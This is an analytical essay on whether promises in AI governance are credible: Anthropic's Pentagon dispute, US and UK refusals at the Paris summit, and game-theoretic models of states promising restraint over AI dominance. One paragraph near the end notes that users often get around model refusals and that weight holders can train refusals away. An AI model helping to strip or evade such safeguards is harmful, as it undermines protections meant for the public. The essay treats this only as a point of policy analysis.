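The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic cared about its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would stop developing a dangerous model. In the same month that the dispute became public, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers would refuse the Pentagon's terms, and that 24 of these would also pause a dangerous model while their rivals carried on. Of the other 60, 24 would pause. An observer who sees a developer refuse the terms should raise their estimate of the probability that it would pause from 48% to 60%. The refusal is some evidence that the developer is generally willing to put principles ahead of money, but a developer could refuse the terms on principle and still be unwilling to pause.

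Even the principle about weapons may be narrower than it looks. Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If that is its main objection, it could accept the Pentagon's terms on these weapons once the models improve, without changing its position.

The title of TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic keeps its promises until they become too expensive. The article notes that the company dropped a binding commitment as its valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion, but accepts that a timeline can't prove intent. The $200 million contract was fairly small for Anthropic, equal to about nine days of cash flow at its rate in the first half of 2026. But the supply-chain label put much more business at risk, and Anthropic still didn't give in, which is hard to explain if it only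 keeps cheap promises.

A pause that lasted as long as the danger did could cost a company far more than giving up some revenue or delaying a product. Anthropic's six-week delay of a model in November 2026 had a known and limited cost, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it had to pause indefinitely while its competitors kept going.

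## What the American and British refusals in Paris revealed

Anthropic risked revenue when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The United States and Britain risked much less in February 2025, when they refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. But signing would also have carried little risk, and 58 other countries signed. As with a pledge that nearly every company signs, a refusal may be better evidence here than a signature.

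### The summit and its declaration

France and India co-chaired the summit on February 10 and 11. It followed the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul but was far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, France moved the emphasis from safety to adoption and investment.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. It also announces a platform for public-interest AI, reaffirms a commitment to start a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It sets no deadlines and no limits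 on any AI system. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

The correct count is 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. News reports gave 60 or 61, and some called all of them countries. The French presidency's first list, dated February 11, has 73 numbered lines, but it includes Estonia twice and 15 organizations, such as UNESCO and Hugging Face, which leaves 57 countries. A corrected list from the AI Action Summit (2025) removes the duplicate Estonia, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the organizations.

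US Vice President JD Vance said in his speech on the second day, transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. But he also called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it. He left before French President Emmanuel Macron's closing address, according to the German broadcaster DW.

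The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, but Britain did. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes an official in the prime minister's office as saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

A late change to the text probably doesn't explain either refusal. The Council of the European Union (2025) had sent its members a nearly identical version on February 7. The main difference was in the governance paragraph, where the final text replaced a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with one that takes note of discussions in international forums. If American and British negotiators saw the same draft, they had several days to object.

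### Why refusing can be more informative than signing

Suppose that every government is either open to international rules on AI or opposed to them, and that an observer thinks a particular government is equally likely to be either. Because signing is almost free, 95% of open governments sign, and so do 70% of opposed ones. The observer's beliefs afterwards should be:

P(open, if it signs) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

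P(opposed, if it refuses) = 0.30 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 86%

A signature moves the observer's estimate by 8 percentage points, and a refusal moves it 36 points the other way. An observer who expects the summit to make the government look more open on average should already think it more open. The possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore cancel out. In this example a signature has a probability of 82.5%, so its small effect balances the large effect of a refusal, which has a probability of only 17.5%.

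This calculation applies to a government that considered the text and rejected it. Many countries with participants in Paris are missing from the list, but some may have sent only researchers or business people, and others may have needed more time. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are not on the Paris list. RUSI reports that several countries from the Bletchley process refused but drew little attention. An unexplained absence has more innocent causes than an announced refusal, so observers should infer less from it.

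The calculation also assumes that only an opponent of international rules has a strong reason to refuse. A government that wants tougher rules might refuse too, because its signature would help a weak text look serious. CSIS notes that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it considered the declaration vague and unambitious.

Adding these governments changes the result considerably. In the next example, they make up 20% of all governments and refuse as often as the opponents do.

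| Government's position | Probability before | Chance that it refuses | Probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to rules and content with the text | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Opposed to international rules | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Wants stronger rules than the text offers | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Given the refusal, the probability that a government is opposed is now only 60%. The refusal also doesn't help distinguish opponents from governments that want stronger rules, since opponents were twice as likely before it and still are.

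An observer in February 2025 would not have started with the same beliefs about both countries. President Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his administration was already writing an AI plan that would avoid what Vance called an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit, and its Labour government had plans to regulate the most powerful models. With the same refusal rates as before, plausible starting beliefs about the two might change like this:

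| | United States, before | United States, after | Britain, before | Britain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and content | 15% | 3% | 60% | 20% |
| Opposed | 80% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Wants stronger rules | 5% | 6% | 30% | 60% |

Although both countries refused, the American refusal almost certainly reflected opposition, while the most likely explanation for the British one is that Britain wanted a stronger text. The American refusal was also less surprising, and anyone who had heard Vance speak that day would have learned even less from it.

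An opposed government's refusal is still a little odd, because the declaration had no force. The United States could have signed it and ignored it, as the 70% in the example do. Either signing would have embarrassed an administration that had campaigned against this kind of language, or refusing was useful in itself, such as for showing European regulators and American companies where the administration stood. In both cases the administration cared about something in the text, and signing quietly would have hidden that.

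### The reasons the two governments gave

A government's explanation for refusing to sign could help an observer tell whether it wants stronger rules or opposes them, but explanations are cheap talk too. A government that dislikes international rules may prefer to say that a text is too weak, because that sounds more responsible.

In the example where a refusing government was twice as likely to be opposed as to want stronger rules, suppose it would say the text is too weak 90% of the time if it wanted stronger rules and 50% of the time if it was opposed. Hearing this explanation reduces the odds of opposition from 2 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so opposition is still slightly more likely.

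Britain's complaint about governance was accurate. The declaration recognizes the need for dialogue and calls for a "global reflection" on a long list of subjects without directing anyone to act. The complaint about national security is harder to assess. The text leaves out military AI, as did the earlier summits' declarations, which Britain signed. But civil AI systems can also help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and the declaration hardly addresses either danger.

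However, a vague text is normally easier to sign than a precise one. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to pinpoint anything in the declaration that the UK government disagreed with. The government said it agreed with much of the text. It objected to what was missing, so critics had no particular sentence to test.

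In July 2025, Twycross (2025), a British government minister, repeated both objections in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. This consistency is at best mild evidence of sincerity, since officials tend to reuse approved wording.

Accounts of why the United States refused to sign rely on unnamed sources and guesswork. The Wire, an Indian news site, cites a Financial Times report that the United States disagreed with the phrasing on international collaboration and multilateralism. CSIS adds reported objections to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and RUSI describes the role of the diversity language as speculation. If the problem was the wording on diversity, the United States might sign a tougher agreement without it, but if the problem was international governance, it would not.

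### What the United States did next

American policy in 2025 was mostly consistent with opposition to international rules. The administration repealed the previous government's limits on AI exports, published a plan for winning the AI race, and withdrew from several multilateral organizations. But it continued some work on safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the administration told federal agencies in April 2025 guidance to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to keep strong safeguards for civil rights. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center still convenes an international network of similar institutes. The voluntary testing framework and company accord of 2026 suggest that the administration objected less to domestic oversight than to international rules, at least when companies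 could opt out.

Two international declarations in February 2026 offer a closer comparison with Paris. The first came from a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first. Others joined later. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a page on the Spanish foreign ministry's website, lists 45 countries, including Britain but not the United States or China.

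Declining to join the A Coruña declaration is weaker evidence that a government is opposed than refusing in Paris, because so many countries declined. If 30% of open governments and 65% of opposed ones declined, which would roughly match the final total, a refusal would raise the probability that a government is opposed from 50% to 68%, compared with 86% in the first Paris example.

The American decision was more telling than that figure suggests because it reversed earlier policy. The United States had endorsed the documents from both previous summits in this series, in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The new document was somewhat more specific, and Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher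 who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS also mentions tension between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland, which could have discouraged the United States from supporting a European host's document whatever it said.

Two weeks later, the United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also told other countries that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination.

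### What the United States would and would not sign

The three texts show how a government could reject global governance and sign an international declaration at the same summit.

| | Paris, 2025 | A Coruña, 2026 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Britain | Refused | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
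| Subject | Civil AI | Military AI | Access to AI and its economic and social benefits |
| International governance | A priority, with support for a UN dialogue | References to UN resolutions and talks on autonomous weapons | No mention of governance, but respect for "national sovereignty" |
| International law and human rights | Topics for a "global reflection" | Compliance with both, where they apply | No mention |
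| Risks | Safety and threats to reliable information | Miscalculation, bias, escalation and loss of control | Security, with "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Equality | Gender equality, linguistic diversity and a narrower digital divide | Help for developing countries | Affordable access to AI |
| Environment | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | No mention | Energy-efficient AI |
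| Specific practices | Few | Legal reviews of weapons, staff training, audit trails and clear chains of command | Voluntary platforms, principles and guides |

The reported objections to wording on diversity and the environment could explain the refusal in Paris but not the one at A Coruña, because the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), mentions neither gender equality nor sustainability. The United States also accepted some such wording in New Delhi, where the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) notes AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and refers to "democratizing" AI. Kratsios, meanwhile, criticized "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" in his speech.

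An objection to the words "international cooperation" doesn't fit either. The New Delhi declaration calls for more of it in its opening paragraphs.

An objection to international governance fits all three decisions better. Both texts that the United States turned down refer to international human rights law and UN work on AI, while the one it endorsed mentions neither. Kratsios also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

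None of the three declarations is binding, so legal force can't explain the difference. But the New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including for a guidance note and a network of scientific institutions, which are plainly not laws. The Paris text uses it once, to describe commitments that companies and governments had made at earlier summits. Floridi's distinction between declarations that lead to binding law and declarations that replace it may help explain why this matters. A government that fears the first kind has a reason to refuse a non-binding text if it supports a UN process, but not if it repeatedly rules out going further.

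The United States may not have obtained this wording. A revised draft dated February 10, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already matched the final version almost word for word. India could have written the text this way from the start to attract as many countries as possible, or softened an earlier version after hearing from Washington.

Three documents are also too few to isolate the effect of one clause. The A Coruña text covers weapons, and a government might want to keep its freedom of action there even if it welcomed international rules on civil AI. In New Delhi, the American delegation had a commercial reason to support the host's declaration, since Kratsios used his speech to announce new financing and technical help for countries that buy American AI.

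Brookings suggests that the endorsement of the New Delhi declaration might reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. It shows that the administration will sign some international texts on AI, which an observer could have doubted after Paris. But 87 countries endorsed the declaration, including Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. If 98% of governments open to such cooperation and 95% of those opposed to it would sign such a text, the likelihood ratio is only 1.03. The endorsement therefore does almost nothing to offset the two refusals.

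The American position became firmer in the year after Paris. Vance had asked for international rules that would help the industry, and a year later Kratsios rejected global governance altogether. This suggests that the refusal was not mainly due to a new administration needing time to decide what it wanted. A team three weeks into office might well have hesitated to endorse a text that its predecessor had helped to prepare, but its position should then have softened as officials settled in.

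The change of government is another explanation for the American refusal. The United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, but those signatures were a poor guide to what it would do under Trump. In Patell and Guest's terms, the type had changed. An observer who treated the earlier signatures as lasting evidence about the United States would have been wrong, and reading the declarations closely could not have prevented the mistake.

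### Whether Britain wanted a stronger text

Britain's later conduct is harder to interpret. If it refused in Paris because the text was too weak, as it said, it should later have supported stronger measures. Critics suspected it was following Washington. The two explanations lead to different predictions about most of what Britain did next.

| Later decision | If the Paris text was too weak | If Britain was following Washington | What Britain did |
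|---|---|---|---|
| New name for its AI institute, February 2025 | More emphasis on security | Less emphasis on bias | Both |
| Promised AI bill | Introduce it | Delay it | Had not introduced it by July 2025 |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Endorse a more specific text | Stay out | Endorsed it |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Refuse a weaker text | Endorse it | Endorsed it |

On February 14, three days after the summit, Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse. These changes match Britain's complaint that the declaration neglected national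 security.

But the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Vance had told the Paris audience that AI must remain free from ideological bias and censorship, so a government trying to please him might have made the same change. The new name is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the institute's work is better evidence. A minister said in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) ten days later that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, and in 2026 the institute was still publishing tests of how leading models behaved without safeguards.

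The AI bill is a better test because it would have imposed real duties. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* says the bill would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing. The government had expected to introduce it soon after winning the election in July 2024 but repeatedly delayed it, which the report attributes to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. One source said ministers also worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross still offered only an "ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

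Suppose a government that wanted stronger rules had a 50% chance of introducing such a bill within a year, and a government opposed to them had a 10% chance. The absence of a bill would multiply the odds of opposition by 1.8. In the earlier example, Britain's stated reason lowered those odds from 2 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. The missing bill would bring them back to 2 to 1.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration also counts against its explanation for refusing the Paris one. The government said it had refused the Paris text because it was unclear about global governance, yet a year later it endorsed a text that didn't mention governance at all. The New Delhi text says that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" is important, but it raises no harder questions about national security than the Paris text did. A defender could fairly answer that a declaration about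 sharing AI's benefits needs no clear account of governance, but much of the Paris declaration was about sharing benefits too.

The A Coruña declaration suggests that Britain was not simply copying Washington. Britain endorsed the text, which made specific recommendations on a security subject, although the United States had stayed out. It also backed at least one Paris document that might have irritated the Trump administration. Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity.

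The prime minister's office denied that the refusal had anything to do with the United States and said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This denial is weak evidence, because a government that was following Washington would be unlikely to admit it. The timing supports the critics more. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminum that would affect Britain, and the BBC reported that ministers wanted to keep good relations with his administration while building closer ties with the European Union. Britain therefore had more reason than usual to avoid siding with Europe against the United States over a declaration it cared little about.

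Refusing, however, risked offending Macron, and the fact-checking organization Full Fact said it could undercut Britain's credibility on AI safety. But the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal as a sign that companies would keep their opportunities to work with American partners.

The most plausible account may be that Britain did want more on security but would not give up much to get it. It could endorse the A Coruña declaration without imposing anything on American companies, whereas the AI bill would have required some of the most powerful ones to hand over their models. On this view, American pressure affected the bill much more than the declaration. An observer who left Paris 60% confident that Britain wanted stronger international rules should have been less confident by February 2026, but would have had no good reason to group Britain with the United States.

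### China's signature in Paris

China's signature on the Paris declaration is very weak evidence that it favors international rules, even though signing could make it look more cooperative than the United States, which refused. China gave up nothing by signing, and the footnote excluding military AI removed the most sensitive subject. Signing may even have benefited China. Vance had used his speech to warn countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, with the Chinese vice-premier sitting a few yards away. By signing alongside France and India, China could present itself as a better partner than the United States, whatever it thought of international rules.

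China has been more reluctant on military AI. It endorsed the modest "call to action" at the first military summit in 2023, but Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that it did not endorse the "blueprint for action" in Seoul a year later. Its absence from the A Coruña list therefore continued an existing policy. China might be wary of specific military commitments, or it might prefer to discuss them at the United Nations. RSIS doubts that a rival UN process explains the low turnout at A Coruña, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

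China's record also makes the American refusal at A Coruña harder to interpret. The United States endorsed the 2024 document and China did not. If the United States was willing to accept restraint only when China did the same, it could have decided after 2024 that signing without China was pointless. It would then be a player in a stag hunt who no longer expected the other to cooperate, and its refusal would not show that it opposed mutual restraint. But an administration that disliked all such texts would also have refused. An observer could distinguish between these explanations only if China endorsed a military declaration and the United States then had to decide whether to join it.

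## Promises between states about power they do not yet have

If the United States and China would each hold back only if the other did, each would need a way to make its promises of restraint believable. This is hardest when one of them expects AI to give it overwhelming power. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could promise not to use such power to threaten another country's survival. A rival that didn't believe the promise might start a preventive war, attacking before the United States became too strong.

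Patell and Guest call this overwhelming power a decisive strategic advantage. A state that had it could get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They aren't sure that AI can provide one, but a rival might start a war just because it believed AI could. A believable promise would therefore make the United States safer too. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

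### A game with three moves

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's 1997 model of signaling in a crisis. State A is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained state gains nothing by dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains a great deal. State A knows which it is, but State B can only estimate the probability. The game then has three moves:

1. State A sends a signal, such as a promise of restraint with a penalty for breaking it.
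2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game.
3. If there is no war, State A gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

In the example below, an aggressive State A gains 100 from dominance, State B loses 100 if it is dominated, and a war reduces each state's payoff by 10. If State A never exploits its advantage, both get 0. State A ties its hands, so it incurs the penalty only if it breaks its promise.

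| What happens after the promise | Aggressive State A, penalty of 30 | Aggressive State A, penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| State B starts a war | −10 | −10 |
| State A keeps its promise | 0 | 0 |
| State A breaks its promise | 70 | −20 |

With a penalty of 30, an aggressive State A promises restraint, breaks its word once it is strong enough, and nets 70. State B can work this out, so the promise shouldn't reassure it. State B should attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that State A is aggressive, because its expected loss from waiting then exceeds what it would lose in a war.

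With a penalty of 120, the aggressive state would lose a net 20 by breaking the promise, so it keeps its word. In general, an aggressive state keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Both types then make the promise, because State B would attack a state that refused, and both keep it. State B learns nothing about State A's type, but it is safe because even an aggressive state no longer gains by exploiting its advantage.

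### Why the promise doesn't reveal State A's type

The promise can separate the two types only if restrained states make it and aggressive states refuse. State B would then attack only those that refused. But an aggressive state that refused would get −10 from the war, while one that made the promise would get 70 with the smaller penalty or 0 with the larger one, so it would make the promise too. Raising the penalty further doesn't help, because a state can always avoid it by keeping its word.

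Patell and Guest can restore a separating equilibrium by changing one payoff. They assume that an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused because its rival might then develop powerful AI too. If this fear lowers the state's payoff from restraint by 15, and the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is 120, the state would get −15 by keeping the promise and −20 by breaking it. An immediate war would give it −10, so it refuses to promise. For this to work, the loss from fear must be at least as large as the loss from war, and the penalty must be at least the gain from dominance plus the loss from war, which is 110 here.

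This version gives State B more information but leads to more war. State B attacks whenever the promise reveals that State A is aggressive, whereas there is peace if both types of State A make and keep the promise. The change also requires a state that would rather fight now than hold an advantage it does not use, which is hard to imagine if its opponent has nuclear weapons.

Sunk costs don't separate the types even with this change. A restrained state would pay at most 10 to be believed, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would pay up to 110, because being believed lets it avoid the war and gain 100 from dominance. An aggressive state would therefore pay any amount that a restrained state would. Spending the money also leaves the third move unchanged, because an aggressive state that has paid still does better by exploiting its advantage. Installment costs fail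 for the same reason, since State A must pay them whatever it does.

A refundable deposit does better because it works like a penalty, but it too must be at least as large as the gain from dominance.

### Growing stakes and changing governments

The penalty must exceed the gain at the time State A can exploit its advantage, which may be years after it makes the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine equal to 10% of national income might deter a government today. If powerful AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be 1% of national income, while the gain from dominance might have grown.

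Damage to a country's reputation might also matter less by then. Other governments can punish a broken promise only if the offender still needs their cooperation, and a dominant state might not. Its own voters might not object to breaking a promise to an adversary if their country benefited. Patell and Guest expect reputation to still matter somewhat, because a country may prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

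Their other general difficulty is the type shift problem. The government that makes a promise may not be the one that decides whether to keep it, as the change of American administration before the Paris summit showed. Leaders may also become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In the model, Patell and Guest give a restrained state a probability *p* of turning aggressive before the third move. State B avoids war only if

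*p* ≤ cost of war / loss from being dominated

The limit in the example is 10%. If each presidential term brought a 4% chance of such a change, the total risk after three terms would be about 11.5%. State B would then attack even a state it knew to be restrained today.

But this calculation holds only if the new government would exploit its advantage. If a penalty is in place, a change of government is dangerous only if the new leaders value dominance more than avoiding the penalty, or can cancel it. A penalty that a president can revoke is therefore much weaker than one that someone outside the country controls.

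### Escrow, automatic penalties and missing capabilities

Patell and Guest suggest three more speculative remedies that would be harder for a later government to undo.

| Remedy | Example | What a rival would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control | The host would act after a breach, and the United States has no comparable chips elsewhere |
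| Automatic penalty | A switch cuts the power to key military data centers after an American first strike | Nobody can disable or deceive the switch, and there are no replacement systems outside its reach |
| Removed capability | American weapons can fire only after an enemy attack | The limits are real, nobody can remove them, and there are no hidden weapons without them |

In an escrow arrangement, an independent party holds the assets, and the United States loses them if it breaks its promise. If the holder had to return them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while the United States used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them after a breach, which would also remove some of the computing power behind the American advantage. But chips become outdated,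 so the United States would have to keep adding new ones.

The right size for the deposit is also unclear, since an amount that seems large today could later be trivial. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts as a possible deposit, because powerful AI wouldn't make them more plentiful. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to do so before the holder could destroy it.

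An automatic penalty doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish the United States. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a partial precedent. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support threats and extortion as well as cooperation. Their example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. An automatic system might act by mistake, and once Perimeter was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it.

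A false alarm that is unlikely in any one year becomes a serious risk over time. If the chance were 1% a year, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years. An adversary might also cause one to shut down American data centers. Letting officials cancel the penalty would reduce this danger, but a dominant state might then find a way to escape it. Human control isn't fully reliable either. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard, although its operators had a minute to override it.

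Removing the capability would give a rival the most reassurance, because State A could no longer exploit its advantage even if it wanted to. Simple limits are probably the most practical. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace needs only location data, whereas a weapon that fires only in self-defense needs a way to determine whether an attack has taken place, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information.

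AI models that refuse to help attack another country would be a less dependable safeguard. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has its weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A model that helps with ordinary science could also contribute to new weapons, so a strict limit might block useful research. Each model may help to build the next, so the limits would have to carry over to each new one. Permanent limits would also be risky, because developers need to be able to correct a model that turns out to have the wrong goals.

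Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such remedies today. They also propose milder steps, such as training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. A later government could reverse many of these, and their wording would also matter. A 2014 war powers bill, for example, covered combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might be over much sooner. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States was close to having such weapons.

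### How one state could check another

All these remedies require states to learn about each other's most secret projects. Brundage argues that governments and researchers should urgently develop ways to do this, because a state or company can afford to be more careful if it knows that its competitors are being careful too. He lists four things that outsiders need to be confident about:

- The developer or user of an AI system won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal the means to do so.
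- Its statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use the technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm others, and there would be visible signs well in advance if this changed.

The last condition partly answers the type shift problem, because a rival may not need a permanent guarantee of American restraint if it can expect enough warning to respond. However, Brundage says in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A year's warning would be valuable, but a few days' warning might only encourage an immediate attack.

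Brundage finds some hope in arms control. Inspectors visit chemical factories without exposing their trade secrets, and rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Brundage suggests starting with similar trials on companies' AI systems. Militaries might eventually test one another's systems, although he thinks this would require much stronger foundations than exist today.

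Computing power is the easiest part of an AI project to track, because only a few companies make advanced chips and large data centers use a lot of energy. But knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are used for, or even by which country. In his RAND essay, Brundage therefore suggests accounting for how much of a country's computing power goes to known purposes and reducing the rest, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

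Even a small share of unaccounted computing capacity could be large. If a country had 10 million chips and accounted for 97% of their capacity, the unaccounted 3% would equal the full output of 300,000 chips. Whether a rival could accept this depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. Tracking chips may also become harder as China makes more of its own, since inspectors would have to follow two supply chains.

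Brundage would also pay people to report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. An engineer might report a secret data center, or a laboratory that showed inspectors the wrong model. Such rewards could make detection more likely in every country, but they would probably work best where informants have legal protection. Brundage recognizes that reporting on military projects could be especially dangerous.

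Verification also assumes that states want to seem harmless. Brundage notes that a military may prefer its AI to look threatening in order to deter an attack.

### Would a rival really start a war?

The numerical example makes war look attractive because State B would lose only a tenth as much from war as from being dominated. Between nuclear powers, the difference is probably much smaller. If State B would lose 80 from war instead of 10, it would attack only if it thought there was more than an 80% chance that State A would exploit its advantage. A fairly weak promise might then be enough to keep the peace.

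Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give other reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss the idea of AI far beyond human ability as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy a rival's program. But they think a state could risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

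In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon doubts that AI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country facing excellent missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory. A strike to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test. If he is right, dominance over a nuclear power is worth much less than the example assumes, and a smaller penalty would deter State A. State B might still attack if it wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent.

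Patell and Guest's model gives pessimistic results, but they argue that a real rival would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, and whether the United States would exploit it. If the rival, State B, put these probabilities at 60%, 50% and 50%, the overall risk would be 15%, and State B would attack under the model's original payoffs. If American measures lowered the third probability to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 9%, and State B would wait.

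This makes imperfect penalties more useful than they are in the basic model. A penalty of 30 can't deter a government that values dominance at 100, but it would deter one that values it at 20. If State B thought both kinds were possible, even a small penalty could reduce the risk enough to prevent war. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

Uncertainty can also make war more likely. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before very powerful AI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. A government that put the risk at 9% could easily revise it to 15% after an alarming intelligence report. Kreps would reduce the danger by making progress more visible. This could prevent false alarms, but if the United States really was close to a decisive advantage, it would also remove the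 doubt that was keeping its rival from attacking.

State B could also make a promise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so there may never be an obvious moment to strike. But he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. In the model, State B would have a reason to break its promise whenever it thought the risk of being dominated was too high.

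Mazarr therefore relies mainly on resilience, including backup systems and data centers that are harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping State A's project, State B would attack only if it saw more than a 20% risk of exploitation, compared with 10% if success were certain. But this protects an aggressive state's project as well as a restrained one's. Making State B more resilient avoids that drawback. If its loss from being dominated fell from 100 to 40, State B could tolerate a risk of up to 25% without attacking, even if it didn't believe State A's promise at all.
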